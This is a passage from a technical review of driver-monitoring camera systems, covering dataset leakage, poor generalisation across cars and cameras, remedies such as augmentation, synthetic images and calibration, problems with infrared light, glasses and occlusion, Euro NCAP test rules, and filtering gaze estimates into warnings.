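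Researchers have had practical reasons for using the weaker test. The competition's official test set has 79,727 images and none of the training drivers, but *Drive-Net* (2020) reports that its labels were not available and used only the training images in its experiments. Inoshita used a random split, saying that State Farm has no driver IDs, but Mofid and colleagues describe a file in the dataset that gives the driver's number for every image. *Vision-Language Models can Identify Distracted Driver Behavior from Naturalistic Videos* (2023) chose State Farm and three other datasets because they identify the drivers, and called it crucial to leave a set of drivers out of training.

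The other widely used dataset comes from the American University in Cairo (AUC). *Driver Distraction Identification with an Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Eraqi, Saad and colleagues, 2019) describes 14,478 frames of 44 people in five cars, labelled with the same ten classes. The frames were cut from video and the transitions between activities removed by hand, which makes the task easier than monitoring a continuous drive. The paper's ensemble of CNNs reached 90% accuracy. The dataset has existed in more than one version, so a score on it is hard to interpret without knowing the split. *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019) notes that the predefined split leaks data by putting the same drivers in the training and test sets, but still uses it for comparison with the best earlier results.

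Practitioners in industry make the same mistake. In interviews for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), one described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Four others gave similar accounts. The standard remedy is to split the data by whatever will be new when the model is used. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) cites Cityscapes, a road-scene dataset in which each city appears in only one split. A subject-independent split separates the data by driver in the same way, but the held-out drivers may still have been recorded in the same car with the same camera as the training drivers.

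### Changing the dataset, the car or the camera

A harder test is to train on one dataset and test on another. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score Softmax Classifier* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on State Farm, AUC and 100-Driver, which includes several cars and four camera positions. They reduced 100-Driver's 22 activities to those it shares with the other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet, without the paper's proposed remedy.

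| Test set | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on both others |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm | 60.9% (AUC), 56.9% (100-Driver) | 75.2% |
| AUC | 48.5% (State Farm), 48.2% (100-Driver) | 60.8% |
| 100-Driver | 49.1% (State Farm), 53.8% (AUC) | 67.4% |

These scores are well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, but far below those on random splits. Some of the loss may come from disagreement among the people who label datasets rather than from misread images. *Cognitive Deep Machine Can Train Itself* mentions a State Farm driver labelled as distracted who may simply be checking the blind spot, and others labelled as driving safely while they look at the passenger and laugh. A network that has learned one dataset's labelling conventions will score lower on a dataset with different ones, even when it recognises the posture correctly.

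100-Driver avoids this problem because its labels follow one scheme across cameras and cars. Duan and colleagues quote the dataset makers' results for six CNNs trained on daytime images from camera 1. The networks scored 44% to 52% on camera 2, 13% to 20% on camera 3 and 4% to 7% on camera 4. Guessing among 22 equally common activities would score 4.5%. The first three cameras face the driver from directions less than 30° apart, while the fourth films from the side.

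Changing the car can reduce accuracy as much as changing the camera's viewpoint. On images from camera 1, networks trained in a Mazda scored 27% to 33% in a Hyundai. Those trained in saloon cars scored 29% to 36% in SUVs and only 2% to 7% in a van. A network can score below chance when it assigns most of the unfamiliar images to a few wrong classes.

Newer video networks have the same weakness. I3D, a video CNN trained on footage from one infrared camera, scored 72.9% on the 34 activities of Drive&Act. Lerch and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy averaged 9.4% when the same cabin was filmed from five new positions. It was 19.8% from the passenger-side pillar, the position closest to the training camera, and 6.6% from the inner mirror. From the steering wheel it was 4.3%, barely above the 2.9% expected from guessing.

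### Seats, sleeves and heat maps

During training, a network can learn any pattern that lowers the loss, such as the shirt of a driver who often phones. If the camera is fixed, the network may also detect a hand near the phone from skin-coloured pixels at one place in the image, which stops working when the camera moves. Duan and colleagues identify windows, mirrors and the control panel as the features that vary most between datasets and mislead the networks.

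Researchers look for such shortcuts with attribution maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. A common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. It computes how strongly the score z of the chosen class responds to each map, averages that response over all positions, and uses it as a weight:

αₖ = average over (i, j) of ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j)

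heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

In Duan and colleagues' examples, an ordinary ResNet-18 has hot areas on irrelevant parts of the cabin, and their modified version has more hot areas on the driver. This fits the idea of a background shortcut. But the maps are coarse. For a 224 × 224-pixel image, ResNet-18's last maps have 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, so a hot cell over a hand could reflect the phone, the fingers or the cuff.

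A sensible-looking map is also little evidence that a network will work on new drivers. Mofid and colleagues found that their network concentrated on the arms and posture in an image it correctly classified as safe driving, but its F1 score was 0.577. Inoshita's maps highlight hands and faces, but the main test used a random split, so the network could have been recognising particular people's hands and faces.

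Changing the images and measuring the effect on the score gives better evidence of what a network relies on. When Mofid and colleagues blurred the faces in both the training and the test images, F1 fell from 0.577 to 0.546. The test drivers were new, so recognising them could not have helped, and the faces probably supplied something useful, such as head direction. Duan and colleagues pasted a piece of background from around the rear-view mirror into test images and added random noise. Under weak noise, their modified network lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. Under strong noise it lost more, which they attribute to the ordinary network's reliance on the pasted background. That may be right, but it means they count opposite results as support for the same conclusion. Swapping the seats or clothes while keeping the driver's posture the same would test more directly whether a network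 relies on them.

### Differences between groups of drivers

The scores above are averages over all test drivers, so they can hide poor accuracy for some groups. The datasets are also unbalanced. Of AUC's 44 participants, 37 came from Egypt and 29 were men, and Mofid and colleagues note the lack of ethnic diversity in State Farm. *Embodied Visual Perception for Driver Fatigue Monitoring Systems* (2026), a proposal for testing such systems, says that standardised test methods covering demographic differences are still lacking.

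Accuracy is likely to vary with drivers' eye shape, especially in a system that compares the eye aspect ratio with a fixed threshold. Suppose the landmark network places the upper lid one pixel too low on eyes 30 pixels wide. The ratio then drops from 0.30 to 0.27 for one driver, and from 0.22 to 0.19 for another whose eyes open less wide. With a threshold of 0.20, the system would count the second driver's open eyes as closed but still count the first driver's as open. Drooping upper lids, which are more common in old age, would have a similar effect.

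Skin tone can affect how well software finds a face or hand. Mofid and colleagues report that their colour-based skin detection works less well on people of colour. They could find settings that suited most of their images only because the drivers and lighting varied so little. The finding doesn't apply directly to near-infrared cameras, which record no colour. The difference between skin tones could be smaller on those cameras because melanin absorbs less near-infrared than visible light, but that needs measuring on the actual camera. A beard may hide the corners of the mouth and the jawline, which could cause errors in yawn detection and, through misplaced landmarks, in the estimated head angle.

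None of these mechanisms gives an error rate. To measure a difference between groups, researchers would have to compare false alarms per hour and missed eye closures in the same car, light and state of alertness, with many people in each group. If only one of five test drivers has a beard, researchers cannot separate the effect of the beard from everything else about that driver, even with ten thousand frames.

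A well-documented press report of a driver wrongly flagged as drowsy shows that a particular system can fail on a particular person, and it may suggest a cause worth testing. Such reports cannot give a false-alarm rate, because nobody has counted the trips without a false alarm. Suppose 100,000 drivers with wide eyes get a false alarm on 1% of trips and 1,000 drivers with narrow eyes get one on 20%. If everyone makes one trip a day, the first group has 1,000 false alarms a day and the second has 200. A count of complaints could therefore suggest that the system works worse for drivers with wide eyes, although drivers with narrow eyes are 20 times as likely to get a false alarm on a given trip.

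### More varied training

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. In the test on five new drivers, Mofid and colleagues raised F1 from 0.577 to 0.636 by rotating images and varying their brightness and colour. Adding copies with blurred faces raised it to 0.657, and adding copies with everything but the skin blacked out raised it to 0.662. If 0.995 is taken as the score on familiar drivers, these augmentations together recovered about a fifth of the loss. Used alone, the skin images lowered F1 to 0.556, perhaps because they remove the steering wheel.

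Real variety helped more in experiments by Duan and colleagues. They claim in their abstract that accuracy on State Farm rose by 21.34 percentage points, from 60.34% to 81.68%, for a ResNet-18 trained on the other two datasets. Pre-training on ImageNet, a standard step, contributed 14.84 of these points, and the new method contributed 6.50. Training the pre-trained network on both datasets instead of one had already added 14 to 18 points.

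The new method replaces the softmax, whose probabilities must add up to 1 across the activities. For each activity i, the network instead spreads its belief over scores j from 1 to 5, and the activity with the highest average score wins:

tᵢ = Σⱼ j · sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the weight the network gives to score j. If "phone" gets a weight of 0.1 on score 3, 0.3 on score 4 and 0.6 on score 5, its average is 4.5. The activities' scores no longer have to add up to a fixed total, so they can all be low. During training, the target scores for the wrong activities also vary at random, which is meant to keep the network from making confident predictions based on one background cue.

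The modification's effect on 100-Driver depends on what differs between training and testing. The table compares the dataset makers' ResNet-50 with the modified one, using daytime images from camera 1. The last column gives the share of the accuracy gap that the modification closed, measured from the original network's accuracy to the modified network's accuracy on a familiar camera or car.

| Trained on → tested on | Original | Modified | Modified, familiar camera or car | Share of gap closed |
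|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 → camera 2 | 50.1% | 56.6% | 76.5% | 25% |
| Camera 1 → camera 3 | 18.4% | 27.8% | 76.5% | 16% |
| Camera 1 → camera 4 | 6.1% | 4.8% | 76.5% | none |
| Mazda → Hyundai | 27.7% | 61.4% | 72.6% | 75% |
| Saloon → SUV | 36.2% | 65.6% | 70.3% | 86% |
| Saloon → van | 5.2% | 40.7% | 70.3% | 55% |

This pattern makes sense because a method that weakens the influence of the background should help when the dashboard changes, but it cannot teach the network what a phone call looks like from the side. The size of the gains is less certain. Duan and colleagues took the original networks' scores from the earlier publication instead of rerunning the networks, so other differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

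A larger network with a different design was no more accurate. SL-DDBD, a 195-million-parameter transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, scored 80.4% on State Farm after training on the other two datasets. The modified ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, scored 81.7%.

Lerch and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results for new camera positions. Their self-supervised method first learns, without activity labels, to produce similar internal representations of colour, infrared, depth and body-skeleton recordings of the same moment. Only a final layer then learns the activities from labels. On the five unfamiliar infrared views, the method averaged 37.3%, against 9.4% for I3D, recovering 44% of what I3D lost. However, it scored lower than I3D on the familiar view.

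Much of the benefit seems to come from the general approach, since a simpler version that matches recordings in pairs averaged 34.9%. The paper gives an average of 32.84% for another older method, but that method's five listed scores average 36.96%, close to the new method's average. Even the best of these networks would get most activities wrong from a new camera position, so a manufacturer that moves the camera would still need to collect new images.

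### Adversarial training and synthetic drivers

Adversarial domain training tries to remove the traces of a particular driver or cabin from the network's features. In *C-DIRA*, Inoshita first sorts the training images by appearance into 30 clusters, which stand in for different drivers and surroundings. A second classifier then learns to tell from the features which cluster an image belongs to. The weights that produce the features change so as to classify the activity well and the cluster badly. Leaving out constant factors, the update is

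w ← w − η · (∂L_activity/∂w − λ · ∂L_cluster/∂w)

where λ sets the strength of the second aim. The minus sign before λ reverses the usual direction of learning, so the features lose information that identifies the cluster. If a cluster happens to collect images of people reaching behind, the procedure may also remove information about that activity.

On the random State Farm split, C-DIRA reached 99.2% accuracy, or 98.7% without the adversarial part, while the plain MobileNetV3 reached 99.5%. Inoshita also held out one cluster of images at a time for testing. C-DIRA was about level with MobileNetV3 on large and medium clusters and clearly better on small ones, which is some evidence that it helps with rare kinds of image. But the driver in a held-out cluster may also appear in the other clusters, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy C-DIRA recovers on new drivers.

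Synthetic images are another way to add variety. In *PQ-DAF*, Sun and Song (2025) extract a driver's skeleton from a photograph and use an image generator to redraw a driver in a chosen pose. They then use a model that handles both images and text to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the result matches a description such as "texting with the right hand", and discard images rated below 0.8. With ten real images per activity, ResNet-50 scored 36.7% on State Farm. Adding an equal number of synthetic images raised this to 54.0%, and adding three times as many raised it to 59.3%. With 30 real images per activity, adding synthetic images raised the score from 64.7% to 88.0% on State Farm and from 50.7% to 71.3% on AUC.

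Adding more synthetic images did not improve every network's accuracy. MobileViT, a much smaller network, peaked at 28.7% with equal numbers of real and synthetic images and fell to 22.7% with three synthetic images for each real one.

The comparison also favors the method because Sun and Song tuned the image generator on 80% of each dataset, thousands of images that the networks without synthetic data never used. They do not report splitting the data by driver or testing on a second dataset. Their results therefore measure gains in learning from few labelled examples, not how much accuracy the method recovers on an unfamiliar person or car. A generator that copies the appearance of its source images may be better at producing new poses than new people.

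### Calibrating to the driver

Calibration adjusts the system to each driver. It is most promising for constant errors, such as a gaze estimate that is always too low. The system can estimate the offset from a few glances at a known target, such as the mirror, and subtract it. In the eyelid example, a threshold set at two-thirds of each driver's normal opening would be 0.20 for the driver with a ratio of 0.30 and about 0.15 for the driver with 0.22. The one-pixel error would no longer make either driver's eyes count as closed.

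It is unclear how much accuracy calibration recovers in practice. Cao and colleagues, for example, calibrated their system for each recording before obtaining their on-road gaze results, so those results apply to a system already adjusted to its driver. Calibration also requires a period when the driver is alert and their eyes are clearly visible to the camera, and it must be repeated when the driver changes. It offers little help to an activity classifier that wasn't trained on images from the cabin, because it is impractical to have drivers demonstrate texting, drinking and reaching behind before setting off.

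## Driver monitoring in difficult light and with a partly covered face

At night, in low sun or when the driver wears sunglasses, the camera may receive too little usable light from the driver's eyes for training or calibration to help.

### Near-infrared light by night and day

At night, the lamp beside the camera supplies nearly all the light the camera uses. This light weakens with the square of the distance, so a face 80 cm away receives only 56% of what it would at 60 cm. AutoSens' *Environmental Factors in DMS/OMS performance* (2026), the summary of an industry conference session, explains that eye-safety rules limit how bright the lamp can be, and that noise in an underexposed image makes pupils and eyelids harder to detect. A face detector may still find the face, which covers thousands of pixels, when the landmark network can no longer locate an eyelid only a few pixels high.

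Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether driver monitoring is harder at night than by day. Rangesh, Zhang and Trivedi (2020), in *Gaze Preserving CycleGANs for Eyeglass Removal & Persistent Gaze Estimation*, recorded 13 people with an infrared camera next to the rear-view mirror. They evened out the contrast of each image and trained SqueezeNet, the best network in the 2018 experiment by Vora and colleagues, to choose among seven gaze zones. After training on day and night images of people without glasses, the network chose the right zone 85.6% of the time by day and 88.8% at night, but it was tested on only one held-out person.

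Sai Sidharth D (2026) found the opposite in *Spatiotemporal Facial Action Unit Detection using Twin Cycle Autoencoders for Driver Monitoring*, a single-author preprint. It used near-infrared recordings of 45 people in a driving simulator to detect action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the brow. The best network had an F1 score of 65.9% in daytime and 59.4% in simulated night, and the other three lost 7 to 9 points. The two experiments tested different tasks, and the simulator's daytime probably involved no direct sun on the face. Both suggest that infrared monitoring is workable at night, but neither shows how a given car's system will perform at night compared with daytime.

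By day the problem is too much light, because sunlight contains near-infrared light as well. Suppose the lamp delivers 40 units of light to the whole face and low sun adds 400 to one side. If the camera sets its exposure so that sunlit skin has a grey value of 250, skin on the shaded side has a value of

250 × 40 / 440 ≈ 23

An eyelid edge with a contrast of 20% is then a step of fewer than five grey levels, which noise can easily hide. A longer exposure would make the shaded eye visible but saturate the sunlit one. AutoSens lists hats, sun visors and roof pillars among the causes of such shadows. The landmark step usually degrades first, but if enough of the face saturates, the face detector may not find a face.

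Engineers can reduce the sunlight in the image relative to the lamp's light in several ways. A filter in front of the sensor can block most wavelengths except the lamp's. Many lamps emit at about 940 nanometres, where water vapour in the air absorbs part of the sunlight. The lamp can also flash in step with the camera. If it delivers the same energy in one millisecond instead of four, the camera can shorten its exposure to match and collect a quarter of the sunlight. Some systems also take a picture with the lamp off and subtract it from the next one, which removes steady sunlight but can't restore a saturated pixel.

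### Reflections in spectacles

A spectacle lens reflects some of the lamp's light like a mirror, while skin scatters it in all directions. An uncoated lens surface reflects only about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on, but a reflection that goes straight into the camera appears as a small, very bright patch. The patch moves when the driver turns or the glasses slip. If it covers the pupil, the gaze step loses its main evidence, even if face detection and head-pose estimation still work normally. Older trackers that rely on the lamp's reflection in the cornea may also mistake the reflection in the lens for the one in the eye.

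*Evaluation of Appearance-Based Methods and Implications for Gaze-Based Applications* (2019) measured how glasses affect gaze estimation, though not in cars. Participants were 50 to 75 cm from the camera, and the measurements followed personal calibration. With glasses, the mean gaze error rose from 2.8° to 4.5° for a CNN that used ordinary camera images, and from 1.0° to 1.4° for an infrared eye tracker. The paper suggests that infrared imaging filters out most reflections on the glasses. That is plausible for reflections of windows and screens in a room, but it doesn't apply to reflections of the tracker's own lamp or the sun. Only four participants wore glasses, so the averages could depend heavily on their frames and lenses.

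Rangesh and colleagues found a much larger effect in cars when the training images contained no glasses. The table gives the accuracy on the one held-out person, who was filmed with and without glasses. Random guessing among seven equally common zones would score about 14%.

| Training images | Tested without glasses | Tested with glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 87.0% | 33.3% |
| With glasses | 76.3% | 73.3% |
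| Both | 82.4% | 61.2% |

Training on images with glasses raised accuracy from 33.3% to 73.3%, so most of the loss in the first row came from distribution shift rather than missing information. Oddly, adding images without glasses to the training set lowered accuracy to 61.2%. Rangesh and colleagues conclude that mixing the two isn't enough, although data from one person is weak evidence for that. The network trained without glasses also did worse on images with glasses at night (20.7%) than by day (43.9%), perhaps because the lamp's reflection stands out more when there is little other light.

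Their remedy was to remove the glasses from the image before estimating gaze. One network learns to erase glasses and another to add them. During training, a face without glasses passes through both and should come back unchanged. An ordinary version of this method can shift the pupils or redraw a reflection as the white of the eye, so the team added a penalty for changing the gaze:

L_gaze = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖T(Aᵢ, original) − T(Aᵢ, reconstructed)‖

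Here Aᵢ is a heat map of the image areas that support gaze zone i, N is the number of zones, and T maps the values to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty grows if the gaze classifier relies on different areas before and after the round trip.

On four new people, average accuracy across zones rose from 75.3% for the network trained on all images to 79.4% for the method with the gaze penalty. The ordinary method without the penalty reached 78.0%, so the penalty accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 points gained. The remaining errors included confusing the road with the speedometer and looking down with closed eyes. Both methods failed when thick frames were combined with strong glare. When a reflection hides the pupil completely, the network can only draw a likely eye, so the gaze classifier may receive a clean picture that shows the wrong gaze direction.

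### Why some sunglasses are harmless

Many dyes used in dark lenses absorb visible light but let near-infrared light through, so the driver's eyes can be clear in the infrared image even when a passenger cannot see them. Other lenses contain an infrared absorber or have a coating that reflects infrared. Nissan's *Driver Monitoring system limitations*, a page of the 2025 Leaf owner's manual, lists sunglasses with high infrared protection as a reason the system may not detect the driver's condition.

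The light from the lamp has to pass through the lens twice, once on the way to the eye and once on the way back. If the lens transmits a share τ at the lamp's wavelength, the camera receives τ² of the light it would otherwise get from the eye:

| Transmittance at the lamp's wavelength | Light returned from the eye | An eyelid edge of 40 grey levels becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 26 levels |
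| 70% | 49% | 20 levels |
| 40% | 16% | 6 levels |
| 15% | 2% | 1 level |

In the last row, almost all the light from the eye is lost, and a reflection from the front of the lens may be far brighter than the eye behind it. Exposing the image 20 times longer to compensate would saturate the rest of the face and blur any movement.

The label on a pair of sunglasses normally gives the share of visible light they transmit, so it is a poor guide to how much light they transmit at the wavelength the camera uses. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a European consumer programme that rates the safety of new cars, therefore defines transmittance at that wavelength.

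In the experiment by Sai Sidharth D, sunglasses had little effect on the detection of muscle movements in the lower face but made detection around the eyes much worse. The F1 score fell from 74.0% to 71.2% for raising the corner of the lips, from 68.2% to 41.5% for lowering the brow, and from 66.9% to 39.2% for tightening the eyelids. The published comparison leaves out blinks and closed eyes, the movements that matter most for drowsiness, although the dataset has labels for both. The dataset's description doesn't give the infrared transmittance of the lenses, so readers can't use these figures to predict the effect of another pair. People labeled the muscle movements, and if they worked from the same infrared images, they must have guessed some of the labels for the hidden parts.

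### Masks, hats, hands and the steering wheel

A face mask hides roughly what sunglasses leave visible. In the common scheme of 68 facial landmarks, it covers all 20 points on the mouth and many of those on the nose and jaw, but leaves the 22 points on the eyes and eyebrows. Gaze and eyelid estimates can therefore survive if wrong guesses about the mouth and chin don't throw off the head pose. To prevent that, the software can leave out the points that a network such as the 2018 stacked hourglass marks as hidden. The head-pose sum then becomes

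Σ vᵢ · ‖uᵢ − π(R·Xᵢ + t)‖²

with vᵢ equal to 1 for a visible point and 0 for a hidden one. The fit loses accuracy because the remaining points lie close together, but the guesses no longer distort it.

The peak of a cap can hide the eyes from a camera near the roof, while a camera behind the steering wheel may still have a clear view of them from below. A long fringe can cover the eyes from either position. A hand over the face hides the landmarks beneath it, and a scarf or beard may hide the jaw.

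The steering wheel's rim, a spoke or a hand at the top of the wheel can block a low camera's whole view, and then even face detection fails. Under partial automation, the car turns the wheel on a bend and can move a spoke in front of the lens while the driver sits still.

Narrowed eyes are harder to classify as an occlusion, because nothing covers them. Nissan lists drivers who narrow their eyes against sun glare, which is a problem for a simple threshold for the reason given in the earlier eyelid example. The sun that makes a driver squint may also wash out the image of the eyelids, so the system has to measure a smaller opening from a worse picture.

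Car manuals are evidence that manufacturers know about these limits. Mazda's *Driver Monitoring Camera*, from the manual of the 2025 CX-90, warns that systems using the camera may not operate normally if the driver wears "glasses or sunglasses". It also lists caps, fringes, scarves, masks, beards and hands, as well as backlight, the setting sun and the headlights of oncoming cars. Less obvious entries include a hot cabin, a second face in the camera's view, and other devices that emit near-infrared light. Deans and colleagues found a warning about sunglasses and hats in the manual of a Cadillac with GM's hands-free system. They also describe an aftermarket fatigue monitor whose specification includes drivers in sunglasses but excludes people with one eye, white eyebrows or rough scars around the eyebrows.

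None of these lists gives a failure rate. A manufacturer has a legal reason to mention every condition that might cause trouble. Mazda's warning about glasses in general can't mean that the system usually fails for the many drivers who wear them. A condition's absence from a manual also doesn't show that the system can handle it.

### What Euro NCAP requires and tests

The Euro NCAP protocol of July 2026 requires the system to keep working in some difficult conditions, while in others it is enough to tell the driver within ten seconds that the system is not functional. To earn any points for driver monitoring, a manufacturer must cover all of these conditions, which it does mainly by submitting a dossier of its own evidence. Laboratories then carry out spot checks under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

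| Condition | Requirement in the protocol | Included in the track tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day) | Work | Only even natural light |
| Clear lenses transmitting over 70%, including thick rims | Work | No |
| Short or long facial hair | Work | Not specifically |
| Face mask | Work | Yes |
| Sunglasses transmitting under 15% | Inform if not functional | Yes |
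| Hat or cap | Inform if not functional | Yes |
| Fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up | Inform if not functional | No |
| One hand at the top of the wheel | Inform if not functional | Yes, for cameras in the instrument cluster |

Lenses that transmit between 15% and 70% fall into neither group, although only 16% of the light passing to the eye and back gets through a 40% lens. The protocol also requires the system to work for drivers whose eyelids are normally 6 to 12 mm apart. If the eye is 30 mm wide, a 6 mm opening gives an aspect ratio of 0.20. Soukupová and Čech tested that value as a fixed threshold for a closed eye, and it would leave no margin between this driver's normally open eye and a closed one.

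In each warning or intervention test, the driver wears one accessory chosen at random: a baseball cap with a large curved peak, a close-fitting hat without a brim, sunglasses with less than 15% transmittance, or a medical mask over the chin, mouth and nose. This is stricter than the previous version, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2025), under which laboratories first tested the driver without an accessory and then used one to repeat a few of the cases that the car had passed. However, laboratories no longer have a matching run without an accessory, so they may be unable to tell whether a failure came from the accessory or from the system's general performance.

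Random selection also leaves many combinations untested. If a laboratory tests half of the places a driver might look, once each, and picks each of the four accessories equally often, it has a one in eight chance of testing a particular place with sunglasses.

The lighting in Euro NCAP's test procedure is much easier than on many real drives. It must be even natural light without strong shadows, and the car must not be driven towards or away from direct sun. Rain and visibility of 1 km or less are also excluded. The procedure does not require tests at night, at a tunnel exit, with oncoming headlights, or with sun from the side lighting half the face. It also does not require tests with reflections in clear glasses, a squint, a hand over the face, or a mask and sunglasses together. The separate drive on public roads may include some of these conditions by chance. On that drive, the test driver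 records irrelevant warnings, such as a distraction alert while looking at the road, so it can reveal false alarms but is poorly suited to finding missed distractions.

To test how the car responds when the monitoring system is not functional, the driver grips the top of the steering wheel and blocks the camera for at least ten seconds. The test applies to cameras in the instrument cluster. A camera near the mirror or on the windscreen pillar is exempt unless the manufacturer has declared that some other occlusion stops it from functioning. Because the car has ten seconds to notify the driver, it need not do so when a steering-wheel spoke blocks the camera for six seconds on a bend. At 100 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in those six seconds.

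#### A gap between degraded and non-functional

A larger gap in Euro NCAP's 2026 wording is that the requirement to inform the driver doesn't mention "degraded" systems. Euro NCAP calls a system non-functional only when all of it is unavailable, so one that loses eye tracking but can still follow the head counts as degraded. The programme's earlier scheme, as Palao described it in a conference paper, required the system to inform the driver if its performance was degraded. Under the 2026 wording, a driver in infrared-blocking sunglasses might receive no notice even though the system can't detect them looking down at a phone without moving their head.

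The sunglasses in the track tests may expose such a system, since many of the runs require the driver to move only the eyes. But the procedure has no rule for scoring a missing distraction warning when the car has correctly reported that the sunglasses are blocking its view.

### What a system can do when the eyes are hidden

Handling a partly covered face starts with detecting the occlusion. The system built by Cañas and colleagues has a separate function for this, meant to indicate when its estimates of identity and gaze region may be less reliable. Its infrared models performed worse, possibly in part because less infrared imagery is generally available for training.

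If the network misclassifies a closed eye as occluded, the system may suppress the warning that a sleeping driver needs. If it misclassifies a dark lens as a closed eye, the system may try to wake an alert driver. Flickering reflections are also difficult to handle because the system has to wait long enough to ignore them without also ignoring a real loss of view.

Once the system has detected the occlusion, it can fall back on the direction of the head. Similarly, if the detector in *SGAP-Gaze* finds neither iris, the gaze network neutralises that input and relies on the rest of the face and the road scene. Either fallback is better than using a false pupil position, but head direction does not show a glance made with the eyes alone, or closed eyes while the head stays upright. Rangesh and colleagues regard head pose alone as unreliable in these conditions.

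The system can tell the driver that it isn't working, so they can take off their sunglasses or move a hand. But the notice doesn't restore monitoring by itself, and a driver who hears it every sunny day will probably learn to ignore it. Euro NCAP permits the audible notice only once per journey and requires a visual message for as long as the problem lasts.

A stricter response is to withdraw hands-free driving. Mercedes-Benz does this with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, which means the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. Deans and colleagues report from its manual that Drive Pilot becomes unavailable if the camera can't capture the driver's eyes or if the driver wears extremely dark, polarising or infrared-blocking glasses.

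A rough example shows the drawbacks of each choice. Suppose drivers spend 100 hours in hands-free mode with their eyes hidden from the camera, and look away for too long twice an hour. They turn their heads in 60% of these cases and move only their eyes in the rest. Using head pose alone causes one false distraction warning every two hours. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

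| Response | Dangerous glances missed in hands-free mode | False distraction warnings | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use head pose alone | 80 of 200 | 50 | Closed eyes go undetected |
| Give a notice and stop judging attention | 200 of 200 | 0 | Safety depends on the driver's reaction to the notice |
| Withdraw hands-free driving | 0 | 0 | Drivers lose 100 hours of the function |

The zeros in the last row mean that drivers no longer look away with their hands off the wheel, though they may still look away with their hands on it. If the system wrongly reports hidden eyes during 2% of another 900 hours, withdrawal removes 18 more hours of hands-free driving. Some drivers would lose far more than others. A person with an eye patch, for example, might never be able to use a system that requires both eyes to be visible.

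A car could also combine these responses by using head pose for the first few seconds, then showing a notice, and then asking the driver to take the wheel. It could also treat the driver's state as unknown and give collision warnings earlier, though attentive drivers would then get more unnecessary warnings. For hands-free driving at Level 2, withdrawal after a short delay has the strongest case, because the driver is the only backup and the camera provides the main evidence that they are watching. The handover needs care because low sun can trigger it while the driver is squinting into the same light.

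## From gaze estimates to warnings, and the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Even with a clear view of the driver's eyes, a monitoring system has to turn a stream of gaze estimates into a decision about whether to warn the driver. It usually does this with filters and timers, which engineers write as explicit rules. In early 2024, two cars using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed, killing three people. In both cars the gaze estimates were probably about right, but the monitoring system still classified the driver as attentive.

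### Filtering errors over time

A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If the network wrongly classifies 1% of them as "looking away", a system that warned the driver on each of those frames would give 1,080 false warnings an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds on average, which is more than drivers would tolerate.

The simplest filter waits until several frames in a row agree. If each frame is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of false runs of at least k frames among N frames is about

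N · (1 − p) · pᵏ

With p = 0.01, this gives 11 false runs an hour if the filter requires two frames, and about one every nine hours if it requires three. The added delay is less than a tenth of a second. But real errors are rarely independent. A reflection may hide the pupil for a second, and infrared-blocking sunglasses can cause the same mistake for a whole journey. The table shows how many false alerts per hour remain when the same 1,080 false frames arrive in three different patterns.

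| Frames required in a row | Wait | Scattered errors | 30 runs of 1.2 seconds | One run of 36 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | about 1,070 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | 0.1 | 30 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 150 | 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sunglasses cause errors like those in the last column. Waiting more than 36 seconds before issuing a warning would suppress that false alert, but a car at 120 km/h travels 1.2 km in that time. Lasting errors need a different remedy, such as detecting that the eyes are hidden.

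A strict filter can also miss real distraction. Suppose the network classifies 95% of frames correctly while the driver looks at a phone. The chance that it gets all 150 frames right over five seconds is 0.95¹⁵⁰, or about 0.05%, so a rule that required an unbroken run would almost never produce a warning. Smoothing avoids this problem. Let x(t) be 1 if the network classifies frame t as "looking away" and 0 if not. The smoothed score is

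s(t) = (1 − α) · s(t − 1) + α · x(t)

With α = 0.1, a single false frame raises the score from 0 to only 0.1. The score passes a threshold of 0.5 after seven such frames in a row, which take 0.23 seconds. With α = 0.02, this takes 35 frames, or nearly 1.2 seconds. A smaller α therefore filters out longer runs of false frames but delays every genuine detection.

Filtering deals with the network's mistakes, but the system also needs a timer, because even when the network correctly detects that a driver is looking away from the road, the driver may only be checking a mirror for a second. A short timer causes many unnecessary warnings, while a long one leaves the car without an attentive driver for longer. At 120 km/h, the car covers 100 metres in three seconds and 167 metres in five.

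Frequent warnings are a problem in Level 2 cars. The NTSB's report on both BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), cites a road study by Mueller and colleagues in which drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5.1 km) on average. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to avoid annoying drivers, and Euro NCAP may withhold points for driver monitoring if it finds serious problems with driver acceptance during its road drive.

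### Ford's timer and Euro NCAP's limits

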